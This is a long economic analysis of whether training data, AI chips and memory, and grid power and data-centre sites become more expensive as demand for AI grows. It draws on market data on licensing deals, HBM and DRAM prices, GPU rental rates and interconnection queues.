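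*Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026) uses published experiments on this effect in a model of the economy. It estimates that the text and images AI now produces contain 8% as much new information as human work. In a simulation where AI suddenly becomes cheaper, it takes over all production, but then its training data get worse and its share falls to about 70%. However, the estimate relies on experiments in which models repeatedly train on AI output. Developers who filter that output and keep the original human text could do better.

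Kim and colleagues offer evidence that generated text can improve training. They had a model with 300 million parameters generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original data. The new model did better than the first, reaching about the loss they had estimated for an infinitely large model trained with strong weight decay. They attribute the improvement to keeping the original data in the mixture. Generated text therefore seems useful when added to real text, though using it as a replacement seems much riskier.

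Collapse could also affect market structure. When many developers compete, each has little reason to care that its output pollutes the web, because its rivals bear most of the harm. A monopolist would bear all of it. In the economic model, the monopolist's high prices protect the data but reduce the use of AI by more than the pollution justifies.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Generated data are safer when software can check the answers, as in reinforcement learning on mathematical problems. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without records of human games.

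These data are expensive more because the problems must be hard than because many are needed. A model that solves a problem half the time needs two attempts on average for each correct solution, while one that solves it 1% of the time needs a hundred. Once a model solves a problem every time, further attempts teach it almost nothing. Developers therefore need a supply of problems that are hard for the current model but not impossible, and some of those problems become too easy each time the model improves.

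Programming is unusually well suited to this. Liu and Duan (2026), in *AI三大投入中，普通企业只有一张牌*, a commentary for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, note that the code-sharing site GitHub hosts more than 500 million projects. Many include the history of changes and discussion, so a model can learn how programmers reached a solution. Automated tests also show whether a program works. There is no comparable test for a legal argument or a medical treatment whose results take years to appear. Villalobos and colleagues thought it unclear whether the success of generated data would extend to such areas.

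### Experts and private records

Paying people to write more general text would be extremely expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people, each writing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words a year. At 0.8 words per token, that is about 88 trillion tokens, roughly what a single heavily trained model might have used in 2026. The writers' wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

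Experts are more useful where a small amount of knowledge can improve a lot of data. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (Yao, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a project by the data company Snorkel AI and the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. Specialists wrote eight rules for finding patients with a certain type of cancer in medical records, then checked and improved the rules using 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. The resulting model identified the cancer type with 93% accuracy.

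Once experts have written such rules, applying them to another thousand records costs little. The cost rises mainly when a developer moves to new subjects, because each needs its own specialists, some of whom are scarce. Demand has been growing quickly. Snorkel AI's valuation tripled in a year to more than $3.5 billion, and its revenue rose about 18-fold, according to Yao.

Other kinds of data require people, but not experts. Yao also describes Mecka AI, which recruits people to wear motion sensors and film themselves making coffee or repairing machines, then sells the data to robot makers. Many people can make coffee, so the cost per hour should rise slowly.

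Private records are a larger stock, but they probably become more expensive as developers use more of them. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Using all of this text would delay exhaustion by about a year and a half. They doubt any developer could use it all, because the data belong to rival companies, much of it is of poor quality, and training on private messages would seriously violate people's privacy.

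Company records can also be hard to use. Liu and Duan write that factories often have equipment from different makers and periods, and that the records don't match. Hospital files usually give a doctor's conclusion but not the reasoning behind it. A developer would naturally begin with owners who have tidy records and little reason to refuse, so the next dataset is likely to take more work or cost more. Ricardo described a similar pattern in farming, which moves to worse land once the best is in use.

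### Who gets exclusive data

The first licensing deals were small compared with spending on compute. Liu and Duan report that Google pays about $60 million a year for posts from the discussion site Reddit. News Corp's five-year agreement with OpenAI is worth more than $250 million, or about $50 million a year, which is a thousandth of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

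The same price could be a serious obstacle for a small developer. A $50 million licence would take a tenth of a $500 million budget, and the price doesn't fall because the developer has fewer customers. Licences can therefore add to economies of scale even when anyone can buy them. The data's owner could offer small developers a discount, since supplying another copy costs almost nothing, but it may prefer to sell only to buyers who can pay the full price.

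Exclusive licences are harder to justify because many developers can use the same data at once. Suppose five developers would each pay $60 million a year for the same posts. The owner can earn $300 million a year by selling to all of them, so a developer who wants exclusive access has to offer more than that. The higher price makes sense only if keeping the posts from four rivals is worth more than $240 million a year to the buyer.

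Some of the leading developers already own exclusive data. Google has its users' searches, emails and videos, as Korinek and Vipra noted, although privacy rules and users' objections may limit what it can do with them. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for about 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. The price doesn't show that rivals lost access to comparable data, and Meta may have valued Scale AI's staff and methods more than any particular dataset.

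According to Liu and Duan, copyright complaints forced collections of unlicensed books offline, while some news publishers stopped suing developers and began to sell them licences. These agreements reopen access for developers who can pay. A developer that trained on the books before they were taken down may keep an advantage over a newcomer, at least until it needs to train on them again.

The most valuable private data have been harder to buy. The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI need more data from industries such as biotechnology, finance and energy, but many companies there don't trust them with it. These companies might still sell at a high enough price, but their reluctance suggests that money alone may not secure the data.

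Drug companies have a particular reason to be careful about sharing data. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* announced work with six organisations, including the drugmaker Bristol Myers Squibb, and the start of Anthropic's own drug discovery programmes. A company that shares its failed experiments with Anthropic could be helping a future competitor. This is close to the case in which Jones and Tonetti expect firms to hoard data, even though society would gain if they shared it.

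Drug companies that are reluctant to share data can still use AI, because they can apply a model to their own records without letting the developer train on them. In September, Jensen (2026) reported in *Novo looks to Anthropic's AI models to 'supercharge' drug development* that the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk had agreed to use Anthropic's Claude Science. Working closely with such customers may still help a developer learn where its model falls short. Anthropic says its partnerships have taught it how Claude needs to improve.

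So far, exclusive data seem to benefit the companies that already hold them more than they benefit the leading AI developers. A drugmaker with unusual records can use them with a model from any developer, or charge for access. This would change if many such owners trusted one developer but not its rivals. Liu and Duan expect private data to give a lasting advantage in medicine, industry and lending, where checking an answer is slow or expensive. They think the advantage is more likely to be temporary in mathematics and programming, because models can generate and check their own data in those fields.

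### What would show that data are the limit

The most useful missing numbers are how many different tokens the leading models train on and how many times they train on each one. In Chai and Xiong's formula, a repeated token loses half its value at about eight passes for a model trained on 100 tokens per parameter. If developers were training on their best text two or three times, they could still get a good deal more from it with more compute. If they were training on it eight times and using elaborate methods to prevent memorisation, a lack of fresh text would probably limit them more than compute.

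A developer could also test this directly by training models of several sizes on two amounts of text, one twice as large as the other. The standard scaling formula has separate terms for model size and data, so it predicts that doubling the text lowers loss by the same amount at every model size. Xu and colleagues found instead that when text was scarce, doubling it helped larger models more. These models had the capacity to learn more than the smaller amount of text could teach them. The study used at most 400 million tokens, so the experiment would have to be repeated on a much larger scale to show whether leading developers have reached this point.

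Outsiders could use prices to test whether good training data are running out. When data are the limit, another dollar spent on data improves a model more than another dollar spent on compute, so developers should bid up the price of data until both dollars bring the same improvement. Data would then take a growing share of their spending. Snorkel AI's rising revenue fits this pattern, but a new supplier could also grow from a small base while prices fell. The price of comparable data over several years would be better evidence, especially if it rose while chips became cheaper.

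If data are the main constraint, progress should also become uneven. Models should keep improving quickly in programming and mathematics, where they can check their own work, but slow down in medicine or engineering, where they depend on records that companies won't share. A slowdown in every subject at once would point to compute or training methods instead. The clearest test would be to give a developer a large new collection of private records in one of the slow subjects. If its models then improved much faster in that subject than those of rivals with similar compute, that would show a lack of data had been holding them back.

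## Whether chips and memory cost more as demand grows

Many developers can train on the same text at once, but they can't each use the full capacity of the same chip, so more demand for AI requires more chips. Chips may be scarce like the best farmland in Ricardo's theory of rent, whose supply can't grow to meet demand, or they may be expensive only until new factories open.

### How companies make an AI chip

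The logic is the part of an AI chip that does the arithmetic. A factory prints its circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers, then cuts each wafer into separate pieces. TSMC in Taiwan does about 90% of this work for the most advanced chips. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supplies the logic with data at the speed it needs. In the packaging stage, TSMC mounts the logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon, with wiring dense enough to move data quickly between them.

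A single chip takes months to pass through these stages, but adding capacity takes years. Epoch AI estimated the shares of supply and the production times in the table. The shares cover Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest US designers of AI chips.

| Stage | Production before shipment | The four designers' share of 2025 supply | When it limited AI chips | Time to expand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
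| Packaging | 8 weeks | Over 90% | 2023 to early 2025 | Capacity about doubled each year |
| HBM | At least 8 weeks | Over 90% | 2025 and 2026 | About three years, if the shortage ends after 2027 |
| Advanced logic | 16 weeks | About 12% | Tighter from 2026 | 4 to 5 years for a new factory |

These shares matter because of Sraffa's point about inputs that several industries use. AI designers needed only an eighth of the advanced logic, so they could get more by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs. They already bought nearly all the HBM and packaging, so they could get much more only if manufacturers expanded production.

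### A bottleneck that moves

Patel, Xie and Wong, in *AI Expansion* (July 2023), identified packaging as the main limit on AI chip supply and expected the shortage to last through the second quarter of 2024. TSMC's packaging capacity rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, but demand grew almost as fast. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the four designers were still using nearly all of TSMC's packaging output in early 2025. The shortage therefore lasted more than six months longer than forecast, which is a reason for caution about current forecasts.

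Packaging doesn't seem to have become more expensive per wafer. It made up roughly 18% of the $22 billion that the four designers spent on components in 2024 and 15% of the $52 billion they spent in 2025, an increase from about $4 billion to $8 billion. TSMC's average capacity also doubled, from about 26,000 to 54,000 wafers a month, so the cost per wafer hardly changed. This is a rough check, because Epoch AI has to estimate packaging prices from financial reports and analysts' figures.

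As packaging became easier to get, HBM ran short. US export controls had closed off most of the Chinese market, which left more memory for US designers, but their new chips needed a lot of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the older H200. By May 2026 all three HBM manufacturers had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to continue through 2027. Large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and the equipment for them.

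Advanced logic may be next. Nvidia's new Rubin chips use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which was already in short supply in April 2026, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps AI developers find chips to rent. Packaging is also still a concern. Parekh quotes a TSMC executive who expects rising demand to "cause a lot of constraints".

The slowest part of the supply chain to expand may be the production of extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. 2ooks' *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, a set of notes on an interview with Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, puts ASML's output at about 70 machines a year, rising to about 100 by 2030. Output would grow around 10% a year, while sales of AI computing power have been more than doubling annually. According to the notes, a gigawatt of AI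 chips requires about 3.5 machines, so the roughly 700 in use by 2030 could support at most 200 GW.

This 200 GW ceiling is more than twice the 90 GW that Epoch AI expected all US data centres to have by 2030, so the machines leave room for several more years of growth. There is less room than the ceiling suggests, because manufacturers also use the machines to make memory and chips for phones and PCs.

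### More computing power for each dollar

The price of a chip can rise while computing power gets cheaper. Nvidia's leading chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but the 2022 chip did 17 times as much computation per dollar, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. It is therefore more useful to measure rising costs by what buyers pay for a given amount of computing.

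In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is a doubling every nine months. There were signs of a further slowdown, but they weren't statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia started reporting sales of its Rubin chips. By contrast, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of Google's chips shipped through its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

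The drop from sixfold to 2.5-fold growth is weak evidence of scarcity. At the start of 2023, buyers spent only about $4 billion a quarter on the chips that Epoch AI tracks. Nvidia's H100 was new, and companies were rushing to catch up with ChatGPT. By the end of 2025, quarterly spending had reached about $60 billion, and multiplying that by six in a year would have been far harder even without shortages.

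The table uses the same data to separate growth in spending from improvement in chips. Computing power sold is spending multiplied by computing power per dollar. The HBM figures are approximate, and the component rows cover only the four US designers.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spending on AI chips | $120 billion | $196 billion | 1.6-fold |
| Computing power per dollar (2024 = 1) | 1 | 1.91 | 1.9-fold |
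| Computing power sold (2024 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 | 3.1-fold |
| Spending on all components | $22 billion | $52 billion | 2.4-fold |
| Spending on HBM | $12 billion | $32 billion | 2.7-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the growth in 2025 came from better chips. Component spending per unit of computing power also fell by about a quarter.

Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 52% of component costs in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, though the second figure could be anywhere from 54% to 73% if all the cost estimates are off. According to the table, HBM's share grew even though spending on it per unit of computing power fell by about 14%, because spending on the other components fell by about 36%.

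Through 2025, then, the cost of computing fell while memory was in short supply. Prices in 2026 are a harder test of whether computing can keep getting cheaper during a memory shortage.

### A fourfold rise in memory prices

HBM is made of stacked layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones, PCs and servers. The same companies make both and can shift some factory capacity between them, so a shortage of one tends to spread to the other.

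DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% more than a year earlier, while shipments were only about 4% higher. These are figures from the market research firm Counterpoint, reported in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Revenue is price times quantity, so the average price was multiplied by

4.69 / 1.04 ≈ 4.5

Counterpoint's average price for the quarter was $1.90 per gigabit, which implies about $0.42 a year earlier, an increase of about 350%. The 4% growth in shipments may be since the previous quarter rather than over the year, because TechRadar describes it both ways. If shipments had grown 20% over the year, the price would still have risen to 3.9 times its earlier level. Contract prices for one common chip rose even more, from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

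When prices rise more than fourfold and output barely moves, factories are probably running close to their limit. Owners of existing plants then earn very high profits, of the kind Marshall called quasi-rents. Samsung, for example, made an operating profit of about $80 billion in the quarter. Meanwhile, phone and PC shipments fell by about 20%. AI companies were getting some of their memory by outbidding other users, as they had done earlier with logic chips.

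HBM did not lead this increase. Its revenue nearly doubled over the year, but its share of DRAM revenue fell in the third quarter because revenue from ordinary memory grew faster. Counterpoint attributes much of the new demand to AI agents, which run software on ordinary servers as well as on AI chips. HBM prices may be catching up, since a Counterpoint director said in October that the newest type was heading towards $4 per gigabit, or about $9,200 for 288 gigabytes.

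Forecasters disagree about how soon the increases will end. TrendForce, another market research firm, expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter and to rise faster in early 2027. The chairman of the memory company Transcend expected prices to level off. The manufacturers expect supply to stay tight into 2028 and beyond, although they benefit when customers believe this and sign long contracts.

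### Can better chips outrun dearer memory?

Computing power per dollar had been growing 49% a year, so prices could rise 49% in a year before buyers got less computing power for their money.

HBM alone is unlikely to raise chip prices that much. In 2025 buyers paid $196 billion for chips containing about $32 billion of HBM, so HBM accounted for around 16% of the price. If designers pass on only the extra cost, quadrupling the price of HBM would raise the price of a chip by 3 × 16% = 48%. HBM revenue only about doubled, and part of that increase may have come from higher volumes.

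Buyers also need the servers around the chips, and these contain a lot of ordinary memory. Ferreira (2026) reports in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* that server makers raised prices by up to that amount months after customers had signed contracts. A 45% increase would cancel almost a full year's improvement, since 1.49 / 1.45 is 1.03. SemiAnalysis had reported in the spring that server makers were raising prices by considerably more than their own costs had risen, to protect their margins in case memory became even more expensive. Some of the increase may therefore disappear before memory gets cheaper.

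The timing of a purchase also matters, because chips improve in jumps. Computing power per dollar grew 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then about doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. If server prices rose 45% in a year, a dollar would buy about 27% less computing than the year before at the slower rate of improvement, and about 38% more at the faster rate. Epoch AI's price series ends in 2025, so it doesn't show which case is closer to what the average buyer faces in 2026.

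Extra spending on memory also improves performance in ways that counting arithmetic operations doesn't measure, because a chip generating text often has to wait for data. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Its measure of agent capacity also accounts for memory and communication between chips. A buyer who mainly runs agents may therefore have gained much more than the 49% a year suggests.

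Developers have made computing cheaper by using less precise numbers, which let the same hardware do more operations, but these gains are running out. They have moved from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit or 4-bit ones, and Epoch AI sees little room to go further. The 49% figure excludes these gains, so their end won't slow that trend, but developers will lose the extra savings.

### Rents in 2026

Chip rents react faster than purchase prices, and they partly separate the demand for computing from the cost of making the hardware. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* has the longest public record of these rents. One-year contracts for an H100 cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023. By October 2025 the range had dropped to $1.45 to $1.95, about 44% lower at the midpoint. TSMC's packaging capacity grew almost fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.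 Newer chips that did more per dollar had also appeared, which lowers the rent of an old chip even without a surplus.

One-year H100 rental contracts rose to between $2.00 and $2.70 by March 2026, although many people in the industry had expected rents to keep falling. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to AI agents and image and video generation, which greatly increased demand for computing. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years before. Buyers had already reserved all the capacity due to open until August or September.

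Advertised prices showed little sign of this. SemiAnalysis' broader H100 index, which includes many posted prices, stayed near $2.80 between November and March. Cloud companies rarely change the posted price of chips rented by the hour, so these chips sell out when demand rises.

Prices on the rental marketplace Ornn moved more sharply. Tunguz (2026) reports that the price of an hour on a B200, a Blackwell chip, rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April. The hourly price of the older H200 then fell from about $7 to $4 within three weeks in May, according to BeInCrypto's *Nvidia’s Most Important Rental Chip Just Got 40% Cheaper*. Computing was still expensive in the autumn, when SpaceX charged about $15 an hour per Blackwell chip in small clusters.

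Chip rents started to fall in November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, published on the 30th, described a "sudden overhang of supply". 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), an account by a Chinese financial news service, reports that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped 30% to 40% within weeks. It adds that the chief executive of Featherless AI, a start-up, had rented Blackwell chips for three to five years at 20% below October's average, and that SpaceX had cut its price for small clusters to between $10 and $12.

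Hourly rents fell less, with Ornn's price for a B200 declining 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. The difference may reflect what buyers expected rents to do next. Suppose a chip rents for $5 an hour, both now and on a three-year contract. If the current rent falls 9% to $4.55 and the contract price falls 35% to $3.25, a buyer who pays the current rent for the first year instead of signing the contract breaks even only if rents average $2.60 over the next two. Buyers willing to wait at those prices would therefore be expecting rents to fall by about half. The comparison is only suggestive, because the real figures come from different sellers and higher borrowing costs also affect long contracts.

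Musk confirmed SpaceX's price cut but said rents for the large clusters used to train big models were still rising. He owns several of these clusters, so he has an interest in saying this. If he is right, the surplus was mostly in clusters too small for the leading developers.

### Ordering more than anyone needs

A shortage can lead customers to order more than they need. Suppose ten companies each need 100 servers, but manufacturers can make only 800 and divide them in proportion to orders. Each company gets 80, so next time it orders 125, hoping to receive 100. If all ten do this, orders rise to 1,250 and everyone still gets 80. If manufacturers then build enough factories to fill every order, they will make 250 more servers than customers need.

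In April 2026, SemiAnalysis described cloud companies hurrying to buy hardware before prices rose further, which made the shortage worse. Customers refused to give up rented chips because they might not get them back.

By December, some AI start-ups had rented more servers than they needed. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that brokers saw start-ups quietly trying to rent out their surplus. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) says one was a well-known company earning tens of millions of dollars a month. It kept paying for its servers when it wasn't training a model.

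Subletting alone doesn't prove a surplus. SemiAnalysis had already seen customers sublet parts of their clusters in April, when chips were almost impossible to find and rents were rising. A company may sublet to make a profit. Subletting while rents fall is better evidence of over-ordering, but the brokers don't give a total for the unwanted capacity.

Other causes could explain part of the fall. 财联社 lists a new US export control order, which left chips meant for foreign buyers in the US market, higher financing costs, and delays in building data centres. The construction delays explain unsold servers better than they explain falling rents. A server that can't be installed is worth less to its owner, but a shortage of data centres should make servers that are already running more valuable.

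The export surplus may also be temporary. If demand kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the market would absorb extra chips equal to 10% of its current purchases in five or six weeks. If rents are still falling in spring 2027, over-ordering or weaker demand will be more likely explanations than the export order.

Chinese companies reportedly stockpiled HBM ahead of US export controls, and Epoch AI estimates that buyers other than the four US designers took about 38% of the supply in the last quarter of 2024. Some of those purchases replaced later ones, so these buyers were using less memory that quarter than they bought.

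Rents have so far followed a shortage cycle more closely than a steady rise in costs. They fell as capacity grew, rose when demand jumped, and fell again when supply caught up in part of the market. Lasting scarcity could still produce such cycles if each one ended at a higher price than the last, and less than four years of data is too little to rule that out.

Rents can't keep falling for long while server prices rise. If a cloud company pays $100 for a server that earns $40 a year after running costs, it recovers the money in 2.5 years. If the server costs $145 and earns $26 a year, that takes 5.6 years, and much better chips will be available by then. The company will probably order fewer servers unless rents recover. Fewer orders would reduce demand for memory, and its price could fall before any new factory opens.

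### Prices after new factories open

If memory prices fell in 2027 while shipments rose strongly, new supply would be the likely cause. If shipments fell too, buyers would be ordering less, and the lower prices would be little evidence of what it costs to expand production.

The price per gigabit will be easiest to interpret once new plants are running at full output. DRAM used to cost 20 to 30 cents per gigabit, and server memory peaked at about $1 in the previous boom, in 2018. If the average falls from $1.90 to well below $1 and manufacturers still earn enough to pay for their factories, most of the 2026 price was a temporary premium for owners of existing factories. Prices near $2 would be more consistent with lasting scarcity, but only if the new plants also cost much more per gigabit to build and run.

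High prices and very high profits together would need another explanation. Demand might still be growing faster than three manufacturers could add capacity, or they might be holding back investment to keep prices up. Their construction plans would help distinguish these cases. A manufacturer that expected high profits and had room to expand would normally add capacity, unless it feared that the boom would end before the capacity was ready.

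Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, reasonably warns of future overcapacity in memory. If prices fell too low to cover the cost of building new plants, manufacturers would delay them, and another jump in demand could start a new shortage. The average price over a whole cycle would then be better evidence of whether memory costs more as demand grows than the highest or lowest price.

Packaging may show sooner than memory whether costs rise with demand. TSMC aims to package 130,000 wafers a month by late 2026, according to Live in the Future, nearly twice its capacity a year before. Its earlier doubling seems to have left the cost per wafer about the same. If the next one does too, packaging capacity, which limited the supply of AI chips in 2023, will have grown about ninefold without becoming more expensive per wafer.

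## Whether power and building sites are running short

Sites where a data centre can connect to the grid are the AI input most like Arthur's Norwegian rivers. Some places have power lines with spare capacity. Once other companies have taken that capacity, a newcomer has to wait, build its own power plant or go elsewhere. The comparison holds if each new site costs noticeably more than the last and nobody can create more good sites at a steady cost.

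### What makes a site good

A good site has spare grid capacity nearby and a grid operator that can connect it soon. It also needs land, optical fibre, a way to remove heat, and neighbours who will accept it.

Land and fibre are fairly easy to find. The largest campuses will soon be a fifth the size of Manhattan, according to Epoch AI (2025), but that is only about 12 square kilometres. Epoch AI estimates that laying fibre costs around $60,000 a kilometre, so a site 100 kilometres from the nearest network would cost an extra $6 million, which is very little for a project worth billions. Cooling can be harder, especially in dry places, because some systems evaporate a lot of water. The hardest things to get are local consent and a large supply of power within a year or two.

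### How large the sites have become

Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its September estimate is that the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months. Computing capacity therefore grew 3.3-fold a year and power capacity 2.3-fold, which implies that computing capacity per watt grew about 1.4-fold a year. This matches the improvement in the energy efficiency of leading AI chips.

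By November the largest site was the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Its computing hardware could draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW), according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Cooling and other equipment typically add another 20% to 40%. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in spring 2028. If the record kept doubling every ten months, it would be about 3,800 MW by then.

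The plans therefore imply a doubling time of about 17 months, which may be an early sign that very large sites are getting harder to find. The evidence is weak because Epoch AI's estimates can easily be off by a factor of 1.4 and a fast builder could still start a larger site. Computing capacity may also keep growing quickly on less power. In the June data, Meta's Hyperion site was due to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s in January 2028, almost five times the record in May 2026.

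Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW. They expect that each year training compute will grow four- to fivefold, chips will become about 40% more efficient, and training runs will last 10% to 20% longer. The middle values of these estimates imply that power grows 4.5 / (1.4 × 1.15) = 2.8-fold a year, near the top of their range of 2.2 to 2.9. The forecast covers demand and does not model whether anyone can supply that much power.

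The full Fairwater campus would need about 2.7 GW, including cooling. If the power capacity of the largest site kept doubling every 17 months after that, it would reach about 7 GW in mid-2030. So even the slower growth would reach the forecast range, provided that one developer could use the whole site for one training run.

### The wait for a connection

Before connecting a power plant or a large customer, a grid operator has to study how it would change the flow of electricity and which lines or transformers would need upgrading. The projects waiting for these studies form an interconnection queue. Plants and customers usually have separate queues, and a data centre can be delayed by both, because new plants may have to come online before the grid can serve it.

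The median time that power plants spend in US grid-connection queues rose from 20 months in 2005 to 60 months in 2025, according to Advanced Energy United (2026), a business association. *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW* (Wilson, 2026) reports that seven grid operators' queues shrank by 460 GW between 2023 and 2026. But much of that drop came from developers withdrawing their requests. Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory, counted more than 750 GW of withdrawn requests in 2025 alone, according to the American Public Power Association. The shorter queues therefore don't by themselves show that the remaining projects will be connected sooner.

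In Texas, where ERCOT runs most of the grid, the queue of large customers seeking grid connections grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, when data centres made up about 77% of it, Latitude Media reports. By late May 2026 it had reached 438 GW, about five times Texas's record peak demand, according to New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*.

Most of these data centres will never be built. According to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*, a company only had to fill out an information form to join the queue, and speculators did so without financing. Developers also request power in several places when they want only one site, much as some companies ordered more servers than they needed. lli-radar's *439 gigawatts are waiting. 3.9 are live*, a tally of ERCOT's public slides, found that by March ERCOT had approved only 9.0 GW to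 start drawing power and had observed 3.9 GW in operation.

More generally, Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that half of all proposed data centres above 100 MW will be built, and that half of those will reach their planned power. That would leave a quarter of the planned total. The share is probably lower in Texas because joining the queue was so easy, but even a quarter of 438 GW would exceed the state's record demand. In June 2026 Texas regulators approved rules for connecting large customers in batches instead of one at a time, according to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026).

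### Capacity prices at the cap

PJM runs the largest US grid, which serves 67 million people from Chicago to New Jersey. It holds auctions that pay power plants for each megawatt they promise to have available in a future year. The auctions' total cost rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. In the July 2026 auction, for the year starting in mid-2028, the price reached its legal cap of $325 per megawatt per day. PJM still fell 6,831 MW short of its reliability standard (PJM 2026).

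Without the price cap, the PJM auction price would have been $554.72, and as much as $776.69 around Chicago, according to New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement*. Utility Dive quotes an estimate that the monthly capacity charge for a 10 MW industrial customer will rise from about $6,000 in 2024 to $70,000 in 2028.

Despite these prices, new plants and upgrades to old ones contributed only 525 MW, about 0.4% of the capacity that PJM bought. This is consistent with a fixed stock of good sites, but there are other explanations. Developers had only about two years between the auction and the date plants had to be ready, too little time to build most new ones, and the cap reduced the reward for building. The queue also kept out plants that developers wanted to build. Works in Progress reports that if PJM had connected 30% of the renewable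 projects that had waited five years or more, the $14.7 billion auction would have cost 63% less.

### Why delay costs more than electricity

For an AI developer, even these prices are small. Epoch AI puts New Carlisle's capital cost at $35 billion, for a site with about 1.1 GW of total power capacity. Suppose it runs at full power all year and pays $80 per megawatt-hour:

1,100 MW × 8,760 hours × $80 ≈ $770 million a year

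Electricity costs $3.9 billion over five years, roughly the working life of the chips. That is about 10% of the combined cost of $38.9 billion. The buildings cost $12 million per megawatt of computing hardware, and if they last 15 years instead of five, electricity's share rises to about 12%. Including staff and repairs would lower the share.

If the price of electricity doubled for all five years, computing at this site would cost only about 10% more. A capacity charge at PJM's cap would be $130 million a year for 1.1 GW, less than 2% of the site's yearly cost of $7.8 billion. At the uncapped Chicago price, the charge would be about 4% of that cost.

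A delay is much more expensive. Suppose the developer has bought $24 billion of chips and other equipment, and the grid connection arrives a year late. If the computing power that a dollar buys grows 49% in that year, as it has on average since 2023, the developer could replace the idle equipment for $16 billion. The delay has cost $8 billion, as much as ten years of electricity. To avoid it, the developer could pay three times the normal price of power for five years and roughly break even.

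When server prices are rising, as they were in 2026, idle equipment loses value more slowly. A developer can also wait to buy chips until the power is ready, but it then gives up a year's use of the site, which may be worth even more. Anthropic's SpaceX lease has about $15 of yearly rent for every $18 of building cost. At that ratio, a $35 billion site would bring in $29 billion a year, though falling rents would reduce this.

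The Norwegian analogy is weakest for power and building sites. In the hydro example, a worse river produces more expensive electricity, and the higher price makes buyers switch to oil. A similar price increase would hardly affect AI developers, for whom the main drawback of a worse site is that it opens later.

### From spare grid power to new reactors

The table lists the main ways to power a data centre, roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The equipment lead times come from Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up*.

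| Source of power | Cost | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spare grid capacity | Normal grid price | Short where lines have room, up to 7 years in Northern Virginia |
| Grid power with cuts at peak times | Normal price plus some idle hours | Can avoid the wait for upgrades |
| Large gas plant on site | Usually above the grid price | 2 to 4 years for turbines, plus construction |
| Gas engines on site | Usually above the grid price | 1 to 3 years for engines |
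| Rented mobile gas generators | Far above a large gas plant | Months |
| New nuclear plant | Very high construction cost | About 10 years |

Cutting data centres' power use at peak times looks like the best-value option. Grids have to be large enough for a few very hot or cold days, so much of their capacity is idle the rest of the year. US grids could serve another 76 GW of data centres if these cut their use by the equivalent of 22 hours a year, according to a study that Epoch AI cites. For a site that costs $7.8 billion a year, 22 idle hours are worth about $20 million. Ostrovsky (2026) notes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that cutting use at peak times poses significant technical problems, and that data centres would already be doing it if it were easy. PJM was planning a version of it in July 2026.

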